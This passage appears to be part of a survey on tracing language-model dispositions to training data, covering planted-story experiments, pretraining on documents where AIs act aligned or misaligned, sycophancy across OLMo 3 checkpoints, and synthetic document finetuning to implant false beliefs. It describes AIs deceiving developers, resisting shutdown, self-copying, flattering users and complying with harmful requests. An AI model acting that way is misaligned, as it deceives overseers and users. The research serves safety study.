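| Repetition | 47% | 90% | 8% |
| Individuals | 45% | 56% | 9% |
| Exceptions | about 40% | 17% | 1% |

The most informative comparison is between the strengthening context and the plain rule. Models trained on context stories passed it 62% of the time, and models trained on repetition stories only 3%. Repetition trained the models to predict "poor" after "The valins are", but adding that the valins had no money almost never raised the probability they gave that word. All the models usually ranked an irrelevant detail above a weakening context, with pass rates from 86% to 97%.

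The 90% pass rate for repetition could reflect memorisation rather than generalisation, because the test checks for a difference in only one direction. A model passes if "poor" is at least about as likely after "The valins are" as after "The short valins are". A model that had memorised the plain sentence and learned nothing about short valins would also pass. To detect generalisation, the test would also need to limit how much less likely "poor" can become when an irrelevant detail such as "short" is added.

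The advantage of the mixture is also uncertain. Random answers would pass about half of the comparisons, so an overall rate of 51% mostly reflects an average of very high and very low scores. Models trained on the mixture saw each story in their larger set once, while those trained on a single kind saw each story four times, so the difference could come from either less repetition or more variety. The confidence intervals cover variation between checkpoints in the last quarter of training, but not between seeds. A gap of two to four points between conditions is therefore weak evidence, though the gap between 3% and 62% is hard to dismiss.

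Mun and colleagues ran similar tests on two open-data families, Pythia and OLMo 3, using 199 real associations such as lemons and yellow. Larger models had more trouble with strengthening contexts, with the pass rate falling from 82% for the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters) to about 50% for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Associations that the training data often stated plainly tended to have lower scores, but the correlations were weak, and none of those for plain repetition was statistically significant. Real associations also differ in many ways besides how often a corpus repeats them, whereas the planted stories let Mun and colleagues vary repetition directly. The collapse in the strengthening comparison with planted stories therefore supports the claim that repetition makes a model's knowledge less flexible much better than these correlations do.

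### Pretraining on documents about AI behaviour

A model that learns that valins are poor has still learned a fact about the world, not a way of acting. Tice and colleagues went further by testing whether text about AI systems changes how a model acts when it is told that it is an AI system.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions first. It based 2,671 of them on articles about AI safety, including blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, and wrote another 1,503 for the held-back textbook set. In one of the article questions, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals that the developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing to comply. The misaligned option usually offers the AI something useful, such as more resources or protection from being shut down.

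For each article question, other language models then wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation took the aligned action, and about as many in which it took the misaligned one. The documents were written as research papers, news reports, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and science fiction. The models were instructed to explain why the AI chose as it did and why it rejected the alternative, without repeating the wording of the options.

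The main models were trained on 5 billion tokens of documents in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. To test whether timing mattered, they also trained models that received only the 500 million tokens in midtraining, and others that received 500 million in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, with replay data making up the other half. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before and after post-training. The post-training figures are for questions asked without a system prompt, the standing instruction that usually tells an assistant how to behave.

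| Documents added | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| None, with AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Aligned, final stage only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
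| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| Misaligned, final stage only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 39.0% |

The usual comparison, which gives the fall from 45% to 9%, is between the model given aligned documents and the model given no added documents. The model given misaligned documents throughout is arguably a better control. It received the same amount of text, on the same scenarios and in the same forms, and its documents differed mainly in what the AI did and why. The model with no added documents came from an earlier project's checkpoint and saw its data in a different order. Compared with the misaligned documents, the aligned ones lowered misaligned choices by about 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions, so the effect came from the behaviour in the documents and not from extra text about AI.

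Filtering is a less precise comparison because it removed more than writing about AI. It lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat more misaligned. But Tice and colleagues designed the blocklist to catch nearly everything relevant, so it also removed much irrelevant text, including many documents about science, software, biology or the military.

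One of the conclusions depends on when the misaligned documents were added. When they were present throughout training, they had no effect on the textbook questions, which made bad behaviour look less likely to generalise than good behaviour. A much smaller quantity added late raised misaligned choices on those questions by 20 or 28 points, so the earlier null result was specific to that training schedule. It may even have been a fluke, because that model became considerably less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain this, and with one run per condition they could not check whether it would happen again.

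### How different the textbook questions are

The aligned documents had almost as large an effect on the textbook questions as on the article questions, but they left misaligned choices so close to zero on both that a difference would be hard to detect. This problem does not affect the misaligned documents, which raised misaligned choices by 29 points on the article questions and 28 on the textbook questions when added in the final stage. Recall of particular scenarios therefore explains little of the result.

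But the two sets of questions are similar in more than format. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both, and they cover many of the same risks. In one article question, the AI discovers a flaw that would let it copy itself to an outside server, and the aligned answer is to report the flaw to its developers. In one textbook question, the AI discovers a way past several layers of safety defences, and the aligned answer is to report it to its operators. A model could answer both correctly out of a habit of choosing whichever option has the AI tell its overseers, without having a broader disposition.

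The questions vary somewhat. In one textbook item, the aligned answer is to recommend a risky but necessary medical procedure, and a model that always avoided causing harm would get it wrong. Tice and colleagues have published their questions and models, so another researcher could score such items separately. If the aligned documents improved scores on these items as much as on the questions about reporting to overseers, there would be stronger evidence that the models had learned a disposition.

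The right answers are also easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues rightly present this as a sign that the questions are valid, since it shows that they have clear answers. But it also means that a model can do well by predicting what people expect an AI assistant to choose, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models may have learned to do just that. The difference between predicting the expected choice and being disposed to make it may matter less for a language model than for a person, because a model's behaviour as an assistant depends on what it predicts an assistant would do. Only tests in which the model acts could show how much the difference matters.

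Two further experiments tested whether the effect reached beyond AI safety dilemmas. One used a personality questionnaire of about 8,000 multiple-choice items, such as how an AI should reply to someone who wants to destroy a rival's business. The aligned documents made little difference to ordinary traits such as openness and agreeableness. The paper's text reports lower scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but a figure caption lists a model trained on misaligned documents as scoring lowest. Post-training removed most of these differences.

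The other experiment changed the training text but kept the test questions the same. Tice and colleagues replaced the aligned documents in midtraining with fiction about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction helped far less than the original documents. They suggest that the original documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the tests, which would be evidence against a general disposition. They also suggest that the fiction may have helped less because many of its tokens describe plot and scenery, or because models of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from everyday settings to dangerous ones.

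The biographies suggest another possible explanation: lack of variety alone might account for some of the fiction's failure. One of the fiction sets had about 880 million tokens but only 5,219 stories, while 500 million tokens of the original documents would amount to well over half a million separate texts. A fairer test would use as many short stories as there were documents.

### What later training preserved

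Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. On the article questions, the model given aligned documents throughout was 36 points better than the model given none before post-training and 22 points better afterwards, so it kept about three fifths of its advantage. The model given the documents only in midtraining kept little more than a quarter of its advantage, and the model given them in the final stage kept just under half. The final-stage documents had the largest effect on the base model, but that model's rate of misaligned choices rose from 1% to 15% in post-training. Large effects on a base model therefore don't reliably predict what the finished assistant will do.

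This was also a fairly weak test of persistence, because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those risks might have brought all the models to the same low rate of misaligned choices. Tice and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which was not trained on their documents. It chose the misaligned option on 15% of the article questions, almost as rarely as their best model. OLMo 3 had different data and more extensive training, so the comparison cannot identify a cause, but it does show that a model can get a low score without the documents.

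Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same, so continued training alone does not remove the effect. They also trained the four main models on three sets of harmful advice, made up of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Each set made all four models broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix gave consistent protection. One model trained on text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

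The model trained on the documents resisted the harmful advice no better than the others did, which suggests that the documents had not made good behaviour harder to dislodge. They may still have taught the model a disposition, since a person with a stable tendency towards honesty might also lose it under enough pressure. But the result limits how much a developer can expect from such a disposition.

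### What small models and generated text leave out

Many tests of disposition make no sense for a small model. The grammar models do not learn meanings. The 68-million-parameter models in *LECAT* write simple stories, which a judge model rated at about 5 out of 10 for grammar and consistency. They could not follow a scenario about a missed sales target. The 6.9-billion-parameter models can choose an option that describes deceiving someone or sabotaging research, but they cannot carry out either.

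This makes negative results hard to interpret. If a small model trained on honest stories fails the far test, it may lack a disposition to honesty, or it may not have recognised that overstating a figure on a loan form is dishonest. Asking the model directly whether the figure is misleading would help to separate the two, if it can answer the question. Larger models would avoid much of the problem, and OpenAI has since tested the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote, as a later section describes. But repeating an experiment costs more with larger models. Each model in the original experiment cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish, so five seeds for each of the four main conditions would have cost about $700,000.

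Generated text poses a different problem, because the experimenter controls the instructions but not the exact words. In *LECAT*, repetition stories were supposed to state the rule with no context. One sample story states that valins are poor, but it also describes a cold, worried valin whose old blanket is too small to cover the hole in a leaking roof. GPT-4o mini added these details from what it had learned about poverty. Mun and colleagues had a language model check the stories against a list of requirements, but a story could meet all of them and still contain information beyond its rule.

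The documents about AI contain more of this extra content because their subject is close to what the models that generated them were trained on. In one sample, a news report, an AI at an invented laboratory decides to make its reasoning easier to inspect. Most of the report explains the AI's motives, at far greater length than a journalist would. Therefore, only the less precise filtering comparison provides evidence about ordinary writing.

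The generators had probably also had safety training, which could affect the two kinds of document differently. One sample misaligned document is a textbook chapter that treats the AI's bad choice as a case study in safety. If many of the misaligned documents include such disapproval, they may encourage bad behaviour less strongly than the aligned documents encourage good behaviour, which might explain some of the difference in their effects when both were present throughout training. Generated text can also pass on hidden traits of the model that wrote it, as the section on synthetic documents explains. Comparing aligned and misaligned documents from the same generators controls for whatever the two have in common, but not for anything a generator does only when it writes about good behaviour. To check for this, an experimenter could have people write some of the documents, or train separate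 models on text from each generator and see whether the effect changes.

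## Using model families whose training data is public

Open-data model families spare researchers most of the cost of training from scratch. Their training text is also more realistic than invented biographies or stories about valins, since it includes the kinds of web pages, scientific papers, code and conversations that ordinary assistants are trained on. But nobody designed that text to distinguish between different explanations of a behaviour.

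### What a release contains

Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, is the best-known early example. The ten sizes that Mun and colleagues tested range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the Pile, a public collection of text, in the same order. Researchers can therefore work out which documents a model had been trained on by any saved checkpoint, and can compare small and large models trained on the same text. However, Pythia contains only base models, so it cannot show what post-training does.

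The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of OLMo 3, including the later stages. It also released the training code, logs and intermediate checkpoints for the models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

| Stage | Main contents | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, academic papers and other natural text | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
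| Midtraining | Code, mathematics and question answering, with some instructions and written reasoning | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, including scientific papers | 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model) |
| Post-training | Example conversations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts | Separate sets for each version of the assistant |

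OLMo 3's developers included instructions and reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. The base model was therefore already trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and an investigator cannot treat it as a model from before such training. For reinforcement learning, the release includes the prompts and rewards but not the model's answers.

Several other families are open to a similar degree. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the previous OLMo generation, which has models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and thousands of checkpoints. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues also count Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open. Apertus and K2-V2 have 70-billion-parameter models, the largest in their comparison. K2-Horizon is a newer family with models of 3.7 and 7 billion parameters and public checkpoints from pretraining onwards. Tülu 3 is only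 partly open, because its post-training data is public but the pretraining data of its base model, Llama 3.1, is not.

### Searching for the source of an answer

Suppose OLMo 3 tells the customer about the faulty heater, and an investigator wants to know why. The investigator first collects many answers, including answers to reworded versions of the scenario, because a single honest reply could be luck. These show how often the model answers honestly and provide typical phrases to search for.

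The second is to look for those phrases in the corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that does this for OLMo models in a few seconds. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It uses infini-gram, a search engine that lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to one another in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, and the search time grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size.

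OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, leaving out any that lie inside a longer match. Many of these will be common, so it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. For an answer of average length (458 tokens), it keeps 23. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

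Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a model's output and its training data doesn't show that the data caused the output. In one of their examples, a model solving a competition problem writes out a calculation showing that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same line appears in its post-training data, but a model that had learned the formula could have written it without that document.

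How a study measures memorisation, including the length of text it counts as a match, can also change which model appears to have memorised more. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same documents, including book excerpts repeated up to 128 times. One model was trained only to predict text from left to right, and the other was also trained to fill in missing passages. The first memorised more passages on a strict test of recalling 32 consecutive tokens (3,279 against 2,230), but the second scored slightly higher on average overlap with the original wording.

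Exact search works poorly on reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed the variables in pieces of code and used OLMoTrace to search for the originals. It did well with snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. With snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how near the top the true source was ranked. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared. Paraphrased prose should cause the same problem, since its words change throughout.

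Looking for paraphrases requires searching by meaning. One way is to sample possibly relevant documents and have a language model label them. Mun and colleagues did this for up to 4,000 excerpts per association, and human checkers agreed with 83% of the labels. For honesty, the labels would have to describe what happens in a text, such as whether someone discloses a fault when they would gain by hiding it.

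Even a thorough search of the training data shows only what the model could have learned. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares the topics in OLMo's post-training data with directions of change that the researchers detected in the model. They found no direction specific to politics, although political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the sampled data. They found three specific to the image generator Midjourney, which was the subject of only about 0.1%. The number of honest sales assistants in the corpus would therefore be a poor guide to how much the model had learned from them.

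### Correlating output with frequency

A search concerns one answer at a time. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) proposes a measure for a whole task, called distributional memorisation, which is the correlation between the probabilities a model gives to outputs and the frequencies of related text in its training data:

*M* = corr(*p*_model(*y* | *x*), *p*_corpus(*y* | *x*))

Here *x* is an input, such as a sentence to translate, and *y* is an output. The corpus will rarely contain the exact pair, so the researchers count how often related phrases from the input and output occur together. In its simplest form, the estimate for a phrase *a* in the input and a phrase *b* in the output is

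*p*_corpus(*b* | *a*) = *C*(*a*, *b*) / *C*(*a*),

where *C*(*a*) is the number of times *a* appears in the corpus and *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of times the two appear together. If the model's probabilities rise and fall with these frequencies, *M* is high.

The researchers applied the measure to Pythia models and the Pile in 2024. Larger models did better at translation, factual questions, world knowledge and mathematical reasoning. Memorisation increased with size only for factual questions. In translation and reasoning, larger models produced more novel outputs, so their improvement did not come from following the corpus more closely.

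A high correlation can still have another cause. Facts that appear often are also easier to infer from other facts, so a model that inferred them would show some correlation too. The measure is also hard to apply to a disposition. "There is a fault in this heater" and "there is no fault in this heater" contain almost the same phrases, and phrase counts cannot show which speaker was honest. The investigator would first have to label the behaviour in each document, which reintroduces the labelling model's errors.

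### Estimating the effect of removing a document

Influence functions address the causal question more directly by estimating how an output would change if a particular document had been left out of training, without retraining the model. Koh and Liang brought the method into modern machine learning in 2017.

Let *θ* be the parameters of a model trained on *n* documents, and let *ℓ*(*z*) be its prediction error on document *z*. The gradient ∇*ℓ*(*z*) describes how that error changes as each parameter changes. If training has reached the lowest average error, removing *z* would shift the parameters by approximately

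Δ*θ* ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*).

*H* is a matrix that describes how steeply the average error curves in every direction. Its inverse accounts for the other documents, which hold some parameters firmly in place and leave others free to move. For an output measure *f*, such as the log-probability of the honest answer about the heater, the predicted change is then

Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*).

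A negative value means that removing the document would make the honest answer less likely, so the document had supported it.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers can avoid writing it out, but Liu and colleagues still describe influence functions as intractable for trillions of training tokens. The derivation also assumes that the error surface is simpler than a neural network's and that the change to the training data is small enough for a linear approximation. That approximation may work for removing one document but not for removing every story about honesty. Near-copies also mask one another's effects, as they do with counterfactual memorisation.

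Practical versions leave out *H* and compare gradients directly. A document gets a high score if training on it would push the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the behaviour itself. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used one such method, LESS, to look for the preference data behind a failure to refuse harmful requests. Removing the 12,000 highest-scoring pairs and retraining lowered the rate of harmful responses from 7.6% to 3.1%. Removing 30,000 lowered it only to 5.8%, so the ranking became less useful further down the list.

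### Following sycophancy through the checkpoints

If a behaviour appears between two checkpoints, something in the training between them probably caused it. Several teams have used this reasoning to study sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers have usually attributed sycophancy to preference training. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their preferences could learn to agree.

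*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on OLMo 3, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 with three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer in mathematics or medicine after the user objects. The second measures how often it sides with the user on a question of opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third counts flattering or evasive responses to people who describe personal problems. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

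| Checkpoint | Gives up correct answer | Shares user's opinion | Flatters or avoids criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78% | 72% | 53% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 80% | 84% |
| After preference training | 64% | 82% | 88% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68% | 94% | 87% |

Preference training raised OLMo 3's sycophancy a little on all three benchmarks, but across the three model families it did so in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the behaviour is in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning. That holds for OLMo 3 on the third benchmark, but its largest rise on the opinions benchmark, almost 12 points, came in the final reinforcement learning stage. The release omits the training text for that stage, so investigators have little to search.

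Yang and colleagues also scored the training data. They took pairs of answers, one agreeing with a user and one disagreeing, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then scored each training example by how far it pointed in the direction of that average difference. Fine-tuning and preference examples had similar average scores in two of the three families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all for fine-tuning.

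These scores are suggestive at best. The highest-scoring datasets tend to involve personas and contain words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the method may partly detect a warm tone. Frontier models that had already undergone preference training also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human preferences could have influenced OLMo 3 through them. Nobody outside the companies that built those models can search their training data.

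Other teams have placed the origin of sycophancy at different stages, partly because they measured different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how strongly a suggestion pulls it away. For the model's own answer *a* and a suggested answer *x*,

gap = log *p*(*a*) − log *p*(*x*),

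and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this gap. The model switches to *x* only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suggestion has a push of 1.5 both before and after post-training, while the gap grows from 1 to 3. The model used to switch and now does not, although the suggestion pulls on it as hard as ever. An investigator who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that post-training had made it less responsive to users.

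Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lines of development, including OLMo 2. Every base model moved towards an answer that someone in the prompt had claimed was right, and moved further if that person was a professor rather than an unreliable source. When a user merely objected in conversation, the base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained model changed its answer more often than its base did. A single sycophancy score would mix these two behaviours, which seem to come from different stages of training.

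The largest study of this kind complicates the second result. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints of 30 model lineages. They gave each model a short moral account, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and wrote a verdict on the model's behalf. Then a user either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. Their measure of capitulation is

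*S* = *P*(change of verdict | opposing opinion) − *P*(change of verdict | neutral remark).

The neutral remark is an important control because, at the end of OLMo 3's first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter model abandoned the verdict 46% of the time without any pressure. Over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, *S* rose from 0.24 to 0.59. The instruction data entered at that point, so it is an obvious possible cause. In Apertus, however, *S* stayed low throughout pretraining, even though the pretraining data also contained instruction-style text. It rose only with supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first public checkpoint onward.

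Differences between the models may partly explain the difference from Yao and colleagues. OLMo 3's base model had already been trained on instructions by the end of midtraining, so base models from different families can differ in how much assistant-like text they were trained on. The difference in setting may also matter, since a model may abandon a verdict that someone wrote for it more easily than its own answer.

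Huang and Cai also examined which questions each model yielded on. Apart from questions where it changed its verdict anyway, the base model's pattern predicted little of the released model's. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a model trained from the same base by another route removed 19%. This counts against the idea that a model acquires one stable tendency to yield in pretraining and keeps it. Two checkpoints can yield equally often on average but on different questions, so an investigator should compare them question by question.

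None of these comparisons can show which text was responsible. OLMo 3 began to receive instructions, reasoning, mathematics and code all at once when midtraining started. To find out which of them mattered, researchers have to retrain from the earlier checkpoint with one of them removed.

### Retraining without the suspected text

Few studies trace a disposition from a model's behaviour to its training text and then retrain the model to check the link. Xiao and Aranguri's work on refusal in OLMo 2 is the most complete recent example. They compared the 7-billion-parameter model before and after preference training, without looking for a particular behaviour. They grouped similar changes and found that the later model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It refused the same request without the addition, and the earlier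 model refused both versions.

The preference data contained 378,341 pairs of answers. The developers collected answers from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and marked the best as preferred. To find the pairs behind the failure, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that triggered it. For each prompt, they ran a harmful answer and a refusal through the earlier checkpoint and computed the difference in activations, then averaged these differences across prompts. They computed the same difference between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the average in direction. Many of the top-ranked pairs were mistakes, in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

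They then repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint, either without the top-ranked pairs or with the preferred and rejected answers switched. They tested each new model on 120 other prompts, with 100 responses to each. The original model gave a harmful response 7.6% of the time.

| How the pairs were chosen | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
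| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Similar gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Similar activations | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Toxicity, as rated by a language model | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The random removals are the matched controls, since they reduce the data by the same amount. Compared with removing 30,000 random pairs, removing those with similar activations lowered the harmful rate by almost 4 points, or more than half. This is good evidence that some of the chosen pairs caused the failure. Switching the chosen pairs lowered the rate by 78% from the original model, but switching random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0%, so some of that improvement did not come from choosing the right pairs.

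Results for the random removals range from 6.7% to 8.2%, which also gives a rough idea of how much the result varies between training runs. The published confidence intervals are about half a point or less either way, but they cover only the choice of prompts. The gap between 2.9% and 3.6% in the third column is therefore too small to show that activations work better than a toxicity rating. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the ratings.

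The failure looks like a habit tied to a format. It appears with many kinds of harmful request and added instruction, so recall of particular examples cannot explain it, but it disappears when the user leaves the instruction out. A standard safety test, which uses plain harmful requests, would have missed it.

Retraining can also show that removing a text is not enough. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) noticed that 83% of the generated reasoning examples in OLMo 3's midtraining data began with "Okay". Starting the base model's answer with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. To test whether the training text had created this link, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token midtraining mix and trained from the same checkpoint, with the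 same data order and seed.

In the model trained on the unedited mix, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave a score of 2.4%. In the model trained on the edited mix, it gave 37.2%, about the same as "Okay" did in that model. This is strong evidence that the wording of the data created the new cue. But "Okay" still worked, even though it no longer appeared in the midtraining data. It had already helped before midtraining, so the model had probably learned the connection earlier. If an investigator removes stories about honesty from midtraining and sees no change, the stories may have had no effect, or the model may have already learned the same thing in pretraining.

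The same base model's refusals also depend on the opening words of its answers. When Wang and colleagues started its answers with "I'm sorry", it tended to refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Starting them with "Okay" and a comma made it refuse less and produce more harmful answers. A tester who saw only the refusals might conclude that the model was disposed to avoid harm, even though much of the behaviour resulted from the first two or three words.

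Removing text from pretraining would settle more questions, but it costs far more. Ettinger and colleagues spent roughly $2.75 million and about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs to produce the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with about 47 of those days spent training the base model. Most investigators can therefore afford only to rerun the later stages or to use the smaller samples of pretraining and midtraining data that the release provides for this purpose.

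### Known text is not designed text

In a public corpus, the texts that might teach a disposition tend to occur together. Websites with careful product descriptions may also have polite customer service, honest reviews and few scams. If models trained on more of this material are more honest, any of those features could be responsible. An investigator can separate their effects by editing one feature and retraining, as Wang and colleagues did with a single word, but an attitude is harder to edit. For example, deleting every text with an honest sales assistant would also remove much of what the model would have learned about shops.

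Showing that the training data contained no relevant example is even harder than showing that a particular document caused a response. If a search finds no document resembling the heater scenario, the model may still have been trained on a paraphrase that the search missed, or on several documents that each contained part of the answer. It may have learned the response from its own unpublished outputs during reinforcement learning. Or another model may have been trained on relevant examples and then written some of the published conversations.

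An investigator can at least measure how much the search misses. The code researchers did this by altering snippets whose source they knew and checking whether the tool could still find the original. The same test would work for stories about honesty. An investigator could take 200 from the corpus, have someone retell each in a new setting, and search for the originals. If the search finds only 60, then finding no match for the heater scenario is weak evidence that the model was never trained on one.

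## Writing synthetic documents and checking what the model absorbed

An experimenter who cannot isolate the relevant text in a public corpus can instead use SDF to teach an existing model a chosen claim. If the trained model then fails a far test, it may have absorbed the claim but have no disposition to act on it, or it may never have absorbed the claim. The experimenter therefore has to measure absorption separately from behaviour.

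### From one claim to 40,000 documents

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that later experiments have adapted. One false claim the researchers implanted was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, with frozen butter in the batter. The steps below use this claim as an example, with some details invented.

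The experimenter starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. It might explain that professional bakers settled on 450°F because high heat sets the crust early, and that bakery ovens wear out sooner as a result. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) shows why this detail matters with another false claim, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The length of the Earth's year might then change, or something might keep it the same. Unless the description specifies such consequences, the documents may contradict one another.

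A language model then splits the description into key facts, such as "the standard temperature is 450°F" and "butter goes into the batter frozen". For each fact, the model lists types of document that might mention it, such as an oven manual, a catering-college handout or a complaint on a baking forum. It then plans specific documents of each type, with different authors and purposes. In one plan, a hotel's pastry chef writes to head office to ask for new door seals because the ovens run at 450°F all day.

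Experimenters can also vary how a document treats the claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* combines 18 document types with six registers, three lengths and four stances, which gives 1,296 combinations for each claim. The four stances are stating the claim outright, assuming it as background, mentioning it in passing and elaborating on it. The chef's letter assumes the claim, so a model learns from it that 450°F affects door seals as well as cakes.

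Next, the language model writes several documents from each plan and revises them to remove placeholders such as "[Name here]" and statements of the true fact. Wang and colleagues found that revision increased belief only modestly once they had fixed a bug in their process. The model writing the first drafts had not received the description of the world, so some drafts contradicted it. Two months before finding the bug, they had reported that revision greatly increased belief. Slocum and colleagues reached a compatible result by starting with poor documents and improving one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the description, or more direct about the claim, raised belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

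Before training, the experimenter should remove near-duplicates and read a sample. The models that write these documents reuse the same names, phrases and plots, so a large corpus can contain much less variety than its size suggests. Telling the model in the prompt what to avoid helps, as does supplying random names. A second screen can discard documents that mention the experiment or describe themselves as fictional.

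In the final step, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on one pass through a mixture of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, which served as replay data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also put a short marker before each document and excluded the marker from the training objective. Without the web pages and the marker, the model tended to mention the claim in answers to unrelated questions (covered in a later section). Generating 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each with Claude 3.5 Haiku costs roughly $80.

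Wang and colleagues write a second description in which the true claim holds, and use both descriptions to generate test questions. An experimenter could use the same procedure to generate documents from the second description and train a matched control model on them. The two corpora would then have the same generator, length and range of document types, and would differ mainly in the oven temperature and its consequences.

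### Quantity, variety and denial

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, belief in a claim usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Implausible claims needed more. Repeating a small corpus worked well for plausible claims but not for implausible ones. One implausible claim was that human reviewers never read code below a comment telling them to ignore it. With the amount of training held constant, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones lowered belief in this claim from 80% to 50%.

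Variety matters even more than these figures suggest, but direct questions alone would not reveal that a corpus was too repetitive. Wang and colleagues compared a model trained on a million tokens of documents with one trained on a million tokens of reworded copies of the description. The two models did about equally well when shown the true and the false account and asked which was more likely. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 texts and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them, with paraphrases of the description as the least varied case. More variety again made little difference to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tasks that required the model to use the claim.

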